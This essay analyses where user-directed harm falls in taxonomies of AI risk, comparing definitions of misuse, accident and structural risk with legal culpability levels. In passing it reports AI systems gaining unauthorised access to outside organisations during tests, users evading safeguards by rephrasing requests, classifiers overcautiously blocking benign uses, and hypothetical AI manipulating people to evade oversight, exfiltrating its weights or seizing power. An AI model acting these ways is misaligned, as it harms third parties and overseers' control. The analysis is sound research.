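# Where user-directed harm falls in the accident, misuse and structural taxonomy of AI risk

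## The three-way split of AI risk and the place it gave to harmful users

Writers on AI risk often sort it into three kinds. Accidents come from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Misuse comes from people who use AI systems wrongly, most clearly when they mean to do harm. Structural risks come from incentives and circumstances, such as competition between companies or states, and would change little if any one person or organisation behaved differently. User-directed harm, which an AI system does to other people while carrying out its user's request, usually counts as misuse.

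The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case, in which schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps, which produce a fake nude from an ordinary photograph, to make and share pornographic images of their classmates, most of them girls. Misuse is the obvious category, since a person wanted something harmful and used AI to get it. It is not an accident, because the app worked as its makers intended. But the pupil can hardly have used the app against its purpose, since The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular apps of this kind specialised in the simulated undressing of women. Many such tools are also free or cheap, need no technical skill and leave the user anonymous, and a user who meets a safeguard in one system can sometimes get round it or find another system without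 one. The risk may therefore also be structural, because stopping one pupil or closing one app might barely change the number of such pictures.

The case involves three parties. The user, here the pupil, is the person or organisation that gives an AI system its task. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model and sets the rules for its use. A third party is anyone else whom the system's actions affect, such as the classmate. Some AI systems, called agents, do more than return a picture on request. They take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, for example by creating files, acting on websites or delegating work to other agents.

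Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developer intended. Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. A nudify app is aligned under the narrower definition because it does what its developer intended. Under the wider one, the answer depends on whether we consider the intentions and values of the pupil who uses the app or those of the classmate in the picture.

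### From two kinds of risk to three

The taxonomy began with two categories, accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) covered accidents, and a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues covered malicious use. In February 2019, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the website Lawfare. They observed that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach in the field, and argued that it left a great deal out.

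They defined misuse risk as the possibility that people "use AI in an unethical manner", most clearly when their motives are malicious. Their examples were deepfakes used for political disruption or automated phishing, and drones used as mobile improvised bombs. They defined accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The two risks had attracted different groups of people, who favored different remedies. Those worried about misuse borrowed from other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, and discussed whether someone should review AI research before publication and how to keep powerful capabilities away from unethical actors. Those worried about accidents looked to engineers to make systems more interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how they behave, and more robust, so that they do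 not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted this work but argued that analysts who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policies then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of the guilty. The chain is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

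Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced states to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. On this view, the timetables contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

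In their account, structural risk differs from misuse and accidents in the counterfactual an analyst has in mind. For misuse, the analyst imagines a malicious individual with different motives, different incentives or no access to the technology. For accidents, the analyst imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, a single actor could have significantly reduced the chance of harm by behaving differently. The structural perspective starts from situations where the level of risk would be basically the same if any one actor changed course. Their analogy is an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

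In their view, AI and the social structures around it affect each other. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, even defensively minded governments would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not directly involve any AI system. They also mention less dramatic effects, such as monopolies (if AI favours big companies), the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy. Existing political and economic structures also shape what people do with AI, and may be an underlying cause of events that look at first like straightforward accidents or misuse.

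Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this second direction with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the brittleness of self-driving vehicles' vision systems, the kind of cause that people thinking about accidents would look for. Later investigations, they report, showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their vehicle look bad next to competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the pressures would have remained, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulation and legal liability to change them.

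The crash is good evidence that an accident can have structural causes, but weaker evidence for the avalanche comparison. By this account, one manager who insisted on leaving the brake on would probably have saved the victim, but might not have changed the general level of risk among companies under similar pressure. Similarly, in the school case, the classmate would be unharmed if the pupil had behaved better, but the number of classmates harmed across all schools may depend very little on him. Much of the disagreement about whether a harm is structural arises because some people mean the particular event and others mean the general level of risk.

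### A perspective or a third box

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a structural perspective that should complement the accident and misuse perspectives. But "accidents, misuse and structure" reads like a list of three separate categories, and people began to use it as one. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) defended the original reading, drawing much of their case from a talk by Zwetsloot. They admitted that they had become confused about where the category ended, especially when a classic accident or misuse risk turned out to have structural causes.

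Taking a structural perspective, they explain, means examining how incentives make actors, including competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that result in harm. Because any risk can be examined this way, it makes no sense, on this reading, to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort should go to "structural risk" rather than to accident and misuse risk. One can instead ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing the actors' incentives would reduce it compared with other interventions.

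Clarke and Whittlestone work through an example of misuse with a structural cause, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had not done. Researchers publish for reputation or to meet a requirement, so language models and the techniques for training them spread, and someone then uses a model to generate misinformation on a mass scale. This is misuse because the people generating the misinformation act with ill intent, and it is also structural because publishing incentives gave them access to the model. In a second example, language models make mass misinformation cheaper, so more bad actors find it worth producing, and trust in online information suffers. Other risks on their list need neither malice nor incompetence, such as markets becoming more monopolistic, or companies and states gradually transferring control to AI systems because they must keep up with their rivals. The structural perspective therefore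 includes some cases of misuse, some accidents, and some cases that are neither.

How user-directed harm is handled depends on whether the three kinds of risk are separate categories or structure is a perspective on all of them. If they are separate categories, every case belongs to exactly one, so once nudify apps are classed as misuse, whoever is responsible for structural risks need not think about them. The three shares must also add up to 100 per cent, so each harmful user an analyst discovers makes AI risk look less structural. If structure is a perspective, neither consequence follows, because both descriptions can be true of every case. "Misuse" describes what the pupil did, and "structural" describes why so many pupils can do it so easily.

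On the perspective reading, any risk can count as structural from some angle, so the word alone does little to help an official decide which team gets a case. In a footnote, though, Clarke and Whittlestone allow writers to define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they make this clear and accept that the category will have vague boundaries.

Even their modest use of the old labels was disputed. They had said that the Uber crash could also be "well-described" as an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence. A commenter under the post objected that the engineers surely realised the change would probably make the cars less safe, and had therefore decided to put looking good ahead of safety. (The law's finer scale, raised in a further comment, runs from intent through recklessness and negligence down to accident.) Someone who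 was apparently a co-author replied that "partly" would have been the better word, and went on to doubt the whole scheme. Things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and sorting each case by what it "mostly" is helps little when nobody can say what "mostly" means. The reply restates in plainer words what the perspective reading had described all along, and gives up only the hope of sorting cases by these causes.

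### The split in the International AI Safety Report

A three-way split also organises the most prominent international assessment of AI risk, under partly new names. Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 100 experts with advisers whom over 30 countries and international organisations nominated, distinguish three categories:

- misuse, "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", which they also call malicious use;
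- malfunctions, where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways;
- systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

They state that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that a risk may fall under several. For example, they place manipulation under malicious use and deal mainly with people who set out to manipulate others. But they also cover companion apps that foster psychological dependence because developers optimised them for engagement, the erosion of public trust in information, and the possibility that AI systems might manipulate people to evade oversight. Those last three would fit equally well under systemic risks or malfunctions.

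No later update appears to have changed the categories. The series' two interim updates both belong to the 2025 edition, and the later one, the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), dates from November 2025, three months before the 2026 report. The United Nations' separate scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026 that groups its findings under seven subject domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, used the older pair of categories when he presented the panel's report. He warned that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophe "either on its own or due to malicious users".

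"Systemic" is not quite a new word for "structural". The systemic risks that Bengio and colleagues examine are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is to say effects of AI on society. The opposite direction, in which competition and careers act on the people who build AI, has moved to their discussion of risk management, where they note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of caution. An Uber-style crash would presumably count as a malfunction on this scheme, with the disabled brake as a failure of risk management. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

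The scheme clearly places harmful users under its first heading, malicious use, but the boundary with the second, malfunctions, is less clear. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or its user intended. If a user gets around a chatbot's safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and obtains help with a fraud, the chatbot has done what the user intended but not what the developer intended. Read literally, the definitions make this event both malicious use and a malfunction. A nudify app doesn't raise this problem, because its developer and its user want the same thing.

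The misuse label does not confine the remedies to the user, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe had feared it would. Bengio and colleagues discuss three measures against fake sexual images, which are limiting access to vetted users, filtering out harmful output, and removing sexual content from training data. A developer can put all three in place before any pupil uploads a photograph. They work less well where the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run a copy and bypass the filters. They also depend on the developer wanting to prevent such images, and the maker of a nudify app does not.

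A change in wording since 2019 affects who counts as a harmful user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe required only that the use be unethical, and treated malicious uses as the clearest cases. Bengio and colleagues require that someone deliberately use the system to cause harm. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate to hurt her meets both definitions. A pupil who makes one as a joke, without thinking about her, clearly meets the first but only doubtfully the second, though the picture and its effect on her may be the same.

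## What counts as misuse, and by whose standard

Whether the joking pupil misuses AI depends on the definition, and writers on AI risk use at least four. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count any unethical use, while Bengio and colleagues count deliberate use to cause harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) ask when it is right to restrict what AI systems can do or who can use them. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", so they exclude accidents and incompetent use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts AI risks by cause and severity, defines misuse similarly, as humans using AI for deliberate harm.

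The fourth definition adds the developer's intent as a condition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a team at Google DeepMind would prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that at least matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the paper, misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to take harmful actions "against the intent of the developer", as when a hacker gets an AI system's help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

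| Source | What the user must have in mind | Standard the use must break |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Nothing in particular, though malice marks the clearest cases | Ethics |
| Anderljung and Hazell | A harmful outcome | None, beyond a judgement that the outcome is harmful |
| Bengio and colleagues | Harm | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Harm | The developer's intent |

A person can meet one of these two conditions, a harmful aim and a broken standard, without meeting the other. As a sign of how imprecise content filters were at the time, Anderljung and Hazell cite OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which warned that a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat might breach the company's content policy. Even if the policy did forbid the picture, the user would have broken a rule without intending any harm. The pupil who uses a nudify app to hurt his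 classmate does intend harm, but the app's maker has no rule against what he does.

### Ethics, law or the developer's rules

An ethical standard covers the most cases, including the pupil's joke, but people disagree about ethics. Anderljung and Hazell leave ethics out of their definition but face the same problem, because someone has to decide which outcomes are harmful. They admit that this depends on values and call misuse an "undeniably contentious and political concept", so they keep to fairly clear cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. This works for fraud but less well for a list like the one they quote from the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo, who in September 2022 called for an investigation into misuse of the image model Stable Diffusion. Her letter mentioned political propaganda, violent imagery, pornography, copyright violations and disinformation, and many people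 who would ban a fake nude of a classmate would see nothing wrong with a violent picture.

The law is more definite, but it differs between countries and changes over time. Anderljung and Hazell note that by 2023 several jurisdictions had only recently introduced laws or voluntary frameworks on non-consensual deepfake pornography. Under a legal standard, a picture made by a pupil could count as misuse while an identical one made a year earlier did not. A government can also write the law to suit itself. One of Anderljung and Hazell's examples of misuse is the Chinese government's use of facial and voice recognition and predictive policing in its persecution of the Uyghurs, which according to a UN report might amount to crimes against humanity. If the police who run these systems break no Chinese law, their actions are not misuse by that country's legal standard. In October 2022, however,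 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly to prevent what it considered misuse of AI for surveillance and human rights abuses.

Developers' rules have the advantage of being written with AI in mind. But if they are the standard, whether an act counts as misuse depends on the tool. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate has misused AI if they used a general-purpose image model whose developer forbids it, but not if they used a nudify app to make an identical picture, even though the harm to the classmate is the same.

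Shah and colleagues nevertheless have a practical reason for including the developer's intent in their definition of misuse. They group risks by the countermeasures that would work, and the countermeasures they have in mind for misuse are ones a developer can take: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and preventing theft of the weights. A developer that approves of a harmful use will do none of these. The clause about the developer's intent is therefore only a small drawback for a company planning its own defences, but a larger one when we want to describe all the harm that users do with AI.

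### What DeepMind's four areas leave out

Shah and colleagues distinguish four areas of risk by what drives the harm.

- In misuse, the user is an adversary.
- In misalignment, the AI system is an adversary, and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- In a mistake, the system causes such harm without knowing it, because the real world is complex. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
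- In structural risks, the harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

They use "knowing" in a very wide sense. A system knows about a harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not state that reason. A loan system that has learned to reject applicants from minority groups is therefore misaligned. A system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody had told it about the funeral.

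Permitted harmful use, which harms third parties but breaks no rule of the developer, can fall outside all four areas. The pupil's request to the nudify app is not misuse, because it does not go against the developer's intent, and for the same reason the app is not misaligned when it complies. The picture is not a mistake either, since Shah and colleagues reserve that word for harm that the user neither asked for nor intended. Nor does the case fit structural risk, because their detailed definition limits it to harms that no human or AI intends, and the pupil intends this harm.

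Harm that the developer itself directs similarly falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse. If an AI company uses its own model to break into a competitor's network, it is both user and developer, so it is hardly acting against its own intent. An employee who did the same behind the company's back would be misusing the model, because the company would object. Shah and colleagues describe their definition as similar to "malicious use" in Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report, which means deploying AI, or compromising an AI system, to undermine another's security. But the 2018 definition does not require the developer to disapprove, so it would include the company's break-in.

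It would be unfair to call this gap a blunder. Shah and colleagues state that their list is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They also focus on harms large enough to affect humanity as a whole, and they set mistakes and structural risks aside for most of their discussion. The gap becomes a problem if other people treat the list as complete, which they might easily do, since Shah and colleagues write that the areas apply to harms from AI in general.

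The gap also shrinks if a developer's "intent" includes more than its written rules. In defining misalignment, Shah and colleagues ask whether the system's designers would endorse the reasons behind its behaviour. If we read misuse in the same way, a user would be misusing a system if they did harm in a way that the developer had never thought to forbid but would object to on hearing about it. Only harm that the developer accepts would then fall outside the definition, as with the nudify app and the company that breaks into its competitor's network.

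### From intent to blameless accident

A harmful aim is no easier to define than a broken standard. "Intentional" and "deliberate" might mean that the user wants the harm, or only that he foresees it and acts anyway. The law grades fault more finely, with a level just below intent, called oblique intent, for harm that is a known side effect.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for US legislatures, uses four terms for guilty states of mind: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, its drafters wanted legislatures to use only these terms and drop older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning. AI risk taxonomies still have "malicious use" as a heading. The code influenced the culpability provisions of twenty-five states, according to England's *Stated Culpability Requirements*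 (2022), and the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* lists the same four terms.

Suppose a trader who repairs boilers uses an AI system to write and post his advertisements. He tells it to say that a rival has no gas licence. The system does so, the claim is false, and the rival loses a month's work. The following five versions of this case differ only in what the trader has in mind.

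1. He acts with intent if harming the rival is his "conscious object", in the words of the *Model Penal Code*. In this version he has invented the claim to put the rival out of business.
2. He acts with oblique intent, or "knowingly", if he is aware that the harm is practically certain. He has invented the claim to make his own firm look like the safe choice. He has nothing against the rival, but he knows perfectly well who will lose the work.
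3. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He heard in a pub that the rival had no licence, suspects that this is untrue, and does not check.
4. He is negligent if he is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it, and his failure to do so departs grossly from reasonable care. He has confused the rival with another firm of a similar name, and checking never occurs to him.
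5. He is blameless if he looked the rival up in the official register, and the register was wrong.

The scale here describes the trader's fault. It isn't meant to predict a verdict, because such a claim would more likely lead to a civil suit from a rival than to a criminal trial.

All four definitions of misuse cover the trader who invents the claim to ruin his rival, though Shah and colleagues' definition does so only if the developer would object. None covers the trader who relied on the register. The definitions differ on the cases in between. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would presumably call it unethical to publish a claim that one knows or suspects to be false, and might say the same of gross carelessness. Anderljung and Hazell exclude incompetent use, which rules out the negligent trader. The reckless trader probably doesn't meet their definition either, or that of Bengio and colleagues, because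 he publishes the claim on purpose but not in order to hurt anyone.

The accident and structural categories do not clearly cover the people whom "misuse" leaves out either. The system wrote exactly what the trader told it to write, so this is not an accident. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses, under malfunctions, harm that users do not intend, but the trader's system did not malfunction. One trader who repeats pub gossip is hardly a structural problem, although thousands of them might be. Reckless or negligent harm done with a system that works properly therefore has no obvious place in the three-way split unless we define misuse as broadly as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did.

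Some taxonomies have a category for careless users. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, borrows a scheme from Slattery and colleagues that lists "overreliance and unsafe use" separately from malicious actors and misuse. This category includes harm from inappropriate use of AI in critical situations, such as a medical emergency, but it is mostly about people who trust AI systems too much or grow dependent on them. The boiler repairer does not fit that description, because he trusted a rumour and spread it with the AI's help.

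Whether harm caused with oblique intent counts as misuse depends on how strictly we read "intentional". In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means "purposely". If writers on AI risk used the word in that sense, a trader who knew that his lie would make a rival lose work, but did not want it to, would not be misusing AI. Few of them would probably accept this, so they must mean something looser. When a law names no state of mind, the Code's default is that acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely is enough for guilt. An AI risk category that covers only harm the user wants is much narrower than that default.

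It can also be unclear which part of a definition the word "intentional" applies to. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a court considers the accused's state of mind separately for each element of an offence, so someone can publish a claim purposely while being only reckless about whether it is true. If a statute names a single state of mind without saying which elements it applies to, the court applies it to all of them, unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. England traces problems this rule has caused in the case law.

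The definition in Shah and colleagues has the same ambiguity. It applies when a user "intentionally instructs" the system to do things that cause harm, against the developer's intent. The reckless trader is misusing AI if only the instruction must be intentional, but not if he must also intend the harm. If users must also intend to go against the developer's wishes, those who haven't read the terms of service, and so don't know what the developer forbids, cannot misuse the system. Shah and colleagues probably mean that the user must intend the harm, since they describe the user as an adversary and write elsewhere of using AI deliberately to cause harm. The law gives a fairly good reason not to require intent to defy the developer as well, because people can normally commit an offence without knowing that it is one.

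A developer will often be unable to tell the five traders apart, because they could all type the same words and a filter that checks requests has only those words to go on. A rule against unverified allegations about named businesses would catch all five, including the one who had researched his claims, whereas a rule against malicious allegations would require the developer to know each trader's intentions. This is probably the best argument for judging misuse by the developer's rules, at least when the purpose is to prevent harm. If the purpose is to assign blame, it would be odd to treat the five alike.

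If the trader instead asks only for an advertisement and the system makes up the claim about the licence, the case is much closer to an accident as Zwetsloot and Dafoe understood it, because the system has behaved in an unintended way. For Shah and colleagues, the classification would depend on what the system knew. If it had taken somebody's joke about the rival seriously, that would be a mistake, much like their example of a system that missed sarcasm and advised people to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. If its training had taught it that invented claims sell boilers, that would be misalignment. But the trader may have been careless here too. He may have posted the text without reading it, or despite wondering whether it was true. Classifying the case only by the system's failure would leave this out.

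### Krueger's objection to "accident"

Developers can be reckless or negligent too, and Krueger (2023) complained in a short LessWrong forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, that the usual vocabulary obscures this. The post concerns existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Krueger expected people to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to everyone else. He considers this the default for any technology that can seriously harm others, unless regulation prevents it.

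Krueger thought "accident" and "misuse" were both the wrong words for a catastrophe that came about in this way. "Accident" makes it sound unpredictable, which absolves the people who researched, developed or deployed the system, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" makes it sound as though someone deliberately destroyed the world. Krueger argued that almost nobody wants that, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. A developer who knowingly makes that trade is reckless in the sense of the *Model Penal Code* if the risk is substantial and the benefit doesn't justify it.

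Many of the replies were about what "accident" means in ordinary English. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that he associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the later DeepMind work, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. He agreed that "accident" conveys a lack of blame when nobody is deploying a product. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, mentioned the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on it had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

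On the other side, a commenter named Olivier Coutu reported that people in road safety are moving away from the word "accident" because it sounds like a child's excuse for breaking a vase. People use the word both ways. Byrnes still found Krueger's reading bizarre, but accepted that others might share it and promised to add a few words of clarification in future.

Replacing the word "accident" was difficult. When another commenter, Evan Murphy, proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence", Rob Bensinger objected that AI researchers would examine their own minds, find nothing that felt reckless, and conclude that the risk was low. He also thought that arguing about developers' psychology would distract people from the properties of the AI itself. He disliked "accident" because it sounds minor, since it covers both breaking a plate and destroying a universe. His prediction about researchers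 is plausible for "recklessness" but weaker for "negligence", because a negligent person is by definition unaware of the risk, so not feeling guilty proves nothing.

The argument was about what would cause a catastrophe as well as about words. Byrnes tried to separate the two by asking whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AGI did not specifically intend or desire. Krueger said he would. One of his reasons was about language, because he thought people would still reason as if nobody could have foreseen the outcome. But he also objected that the new phrase still assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", a single program that somebody runs, and so leaves out many of the possible risks.

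Choosing different terms won't settle whether he is right about that. If the main danger is a single system that escapes its makers' control, the most important task is the technical one of working out how to build such a system safely, which Byrnes calls writing the manual. If the main danger is instead that competition drives everyone to neglect known risks, developers may ignore even a good manual. Krueger told Shah that he disliked "accident" partly because it leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. He also thought it would be significantly easier to coordinate on never building AGI than on building it only once it is safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off AGI forever, and thought people would need the manual sooner or later.

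Byrnes wanted some distinction for a practical reason. When he warns that AI might kill everyone, people new to the subject tend to assume that somebody will use AI to do it, even after he has explained many times that he means an outcome the AI's makers never wanted. Bensinger proposed dividing the cases by whether the developers intended the bad result. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, the result would count as an accident, since his plans would make no difference to what happened. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome, or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. This is roughly the legal distinction between acting purposely and acting knowingly. Krueger's own view was that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

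Krueger later said his main target was the pairing of "accident" with "misuse", and on that point he largely won over Byrnes, his most persistent critic. Byrnes described a war in which each side tells its AGI to win, and the fighting kills everyone. Both systems did what their generals wanted, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor, so the result is neither an accident nor misuse in his sense. He concluded that the pair is not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI, but he still maintained that one can usually tell whether an AGI did what its designers wanted. Krueger was less sure, and replied that even in the war it would be odd to say that the designers intended everyone to die.

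The people in this discussion mostly imagined one group that both builds and runs the AI, which matters when classifying user-directed harm. Bensinger asked whether the developers intended the harm, and if they did, he was content to call it misuse. Shah and colleagues count harm as misuse only if the developer did not intend it. The two definitions therefore give opposite answers about a hacker who turns a company's model against a power grid, and about a developer who uses its own AI to seize power. Bensinger had the second kind of case in mind, since he listed global totalitarianism among the risks that would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

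Krueger's complaint about "misuse" does not apply well to smaller harms, because almost nobody wants human extinction but plenty of people want to defraud a stranger or humiliate a classmate. Murphy said that "misuse" still seemed a good description of people who try to do unsavoury things with an AI aligned with them. Krueger agreed somewhat, but wanted to concentrate on extinction because arguments about unsavoury uses too easily become political. His complaint about the gap between "accident" and "misuse" applies much better to smaller harms, such as when a trader repeats a rumour that he suspects is false. Calling this an accident understates his responsibility, but most definitions of misuse require an aim he did not have.

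## When a system carries out a harmful request

Krueger thought people used the word "accident" too readily for disasters that somebody could have foreseen. One could argue that the word also covers deliberate misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, and developers train their systems to refuse harmful requests. On this argument, a chatbot that helps a fraudster on request has malfunctioned, so the fraud is an accident as well as misuse.

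The claim about training is true of the best-known developers. As *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains, a language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, whatever values they express. The developer then trains it on examples of preferred responses, and afterwards on scores that reward some answers and penalise others. The usual aim is a helpful, honest and harmless model, and a harmless model should not perform dangerous tasks. Riedl and Desai expect this training to carry over to agents, so that an agent will often refuse a malicious user's plan. The makers of nudify apps do not have this aim, so the argument does not apply to them.

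The definition of an accident is a bigger problem, because it does not specify whose intentions count. The argument works if the developer's count, since the developer wanted the chatbot to refuse and it helped with a fraud, but it fails if the user's count, because the fraudster got what he asked for.

Writers on AI have used both standards. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to do what either party intended. Riedl and Desai judge by the user's wishes. They call an agent an "errant tool" when it exceeds those wishes, as when a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, and a "bad tool" when it lets a malicious user do harm faster and on a larger scale. They treat accidents as errant-tool problems, so a fraud the user asked for would not count as an accident.

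### Four combinations of intentions

A system can do what both the user and the developer intended, what only the user intended, what only the developer intended, or what neither intended. Third parties can come to harm in all four cases.

| | Developer's intention met | Developer's intention not met |
|---|---|---|
| **User's intention met** | A nudify app makes a fake nude of a pupil's classmate | A chatbot helps a user defraud a stranger, although its developer trained it to refuse |
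| **User's intention not met** | A safety filter stops a clinic's engineer from testing the clinic's defences, and intruders later steal patients' records | A model breaks into an outside organisation's systems during a security test |

The clinic is invented, but the policy behind the example is real. Anthropic publishes a system card for each of its Claude models, describing the model's tests and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that its classifiers, programs that screen what passes between user and model, will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". Riedl and Desai give a commercial example of the same combination. A shopping agent buys an item for $450 instead of $425 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller, so the user overpays and the cheaper seller loses a sale.

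Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic was testing its own models, so it was in effect both developer and user, and it had not wanted them to do this. The incidents were therefore accidents whether judged by the developer's intent or the user's.

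User-directed harm appears only in the top row of the table, because in the bottom row the system did not do what the user asked. The refusal argument therefore applies only to the cell with the fraud, and cannot make the pupil's picture an accident. That cell is also the only one Shah and colleagues would call misuse. The developer's disapproval makes the fraud misuse under their definition and an accident under the refusal argument. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) cites a real case that belongs in the same cell, Anthropic's 2025 report on disrupting what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

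In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misuse from misalignment but allow that the two can coexist. In misuse, the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what he can accomplish. The AI's behaviour need not diverge from his intention. In misalignment, the system's behaviour diverges from the objectives or constraints that people intended for it. The paper uses "accidental" for unintended harm, which can arise even when developers and users both want a good outcome. The fraud isn't accidental in this sense, because the fraudster meant to do harm.

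A system that follows instructions perfectly will not prevent harm when the instruction is harmful, so for safeguards Sienicki and Sienicki look to access controls, authorisation and limits on what the system will help with. Misuse, unlike a break-in that no user wanted, also raises the question of how much the AI added to what the user could have done alone. They think answering it requires comparing the result with a defined baseline.

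A developer presumably intends a ban on fraud as one of the chatbot's constraints, so a chatbot that helps a fraudster may show both mechanisms at once. The refusal argument supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the two mechanisms are the same. The fraud does not happen if the fraudster changes his mind, even though the chatbot would still have helped. A refusal stops this attempt, but he still wants to defraud someone and may find another system. Anthropic's tests had no malicious user whose change of mind could have prevented the break-ins.

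### How better alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that better alignment may often mean more misuse. As a first approximation, they call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. If they are right, complying with a harmful request can't simply be misalignment, because better alignment would then always mean less misuse. They are writing about AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, a stronger definition than Shah and colleagues use, but they think the same trade-off might exist in milder form today.

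Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with the danger of misalignment. An AGI with the wrong goals might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. The usual remedy is to align its goals with those of some group of people, which they call the alignment target. But a system aligned with one group gives no weight to the interests of everyone else, and members of the group can use it against outsiders. They take this point from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who wrote in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. Misalignment is dangerous, but it also hinders this kind of misuse, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably pursue his goals.

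Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this settles the matter by definition. If the alignment target included every being with moral standing, nobody would be left outside it. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power yet too unreliable for a dictator to use. Or it might pose both dangers, if it were still capable of seizing power but obedient enough to carry out a single catastrophic order.

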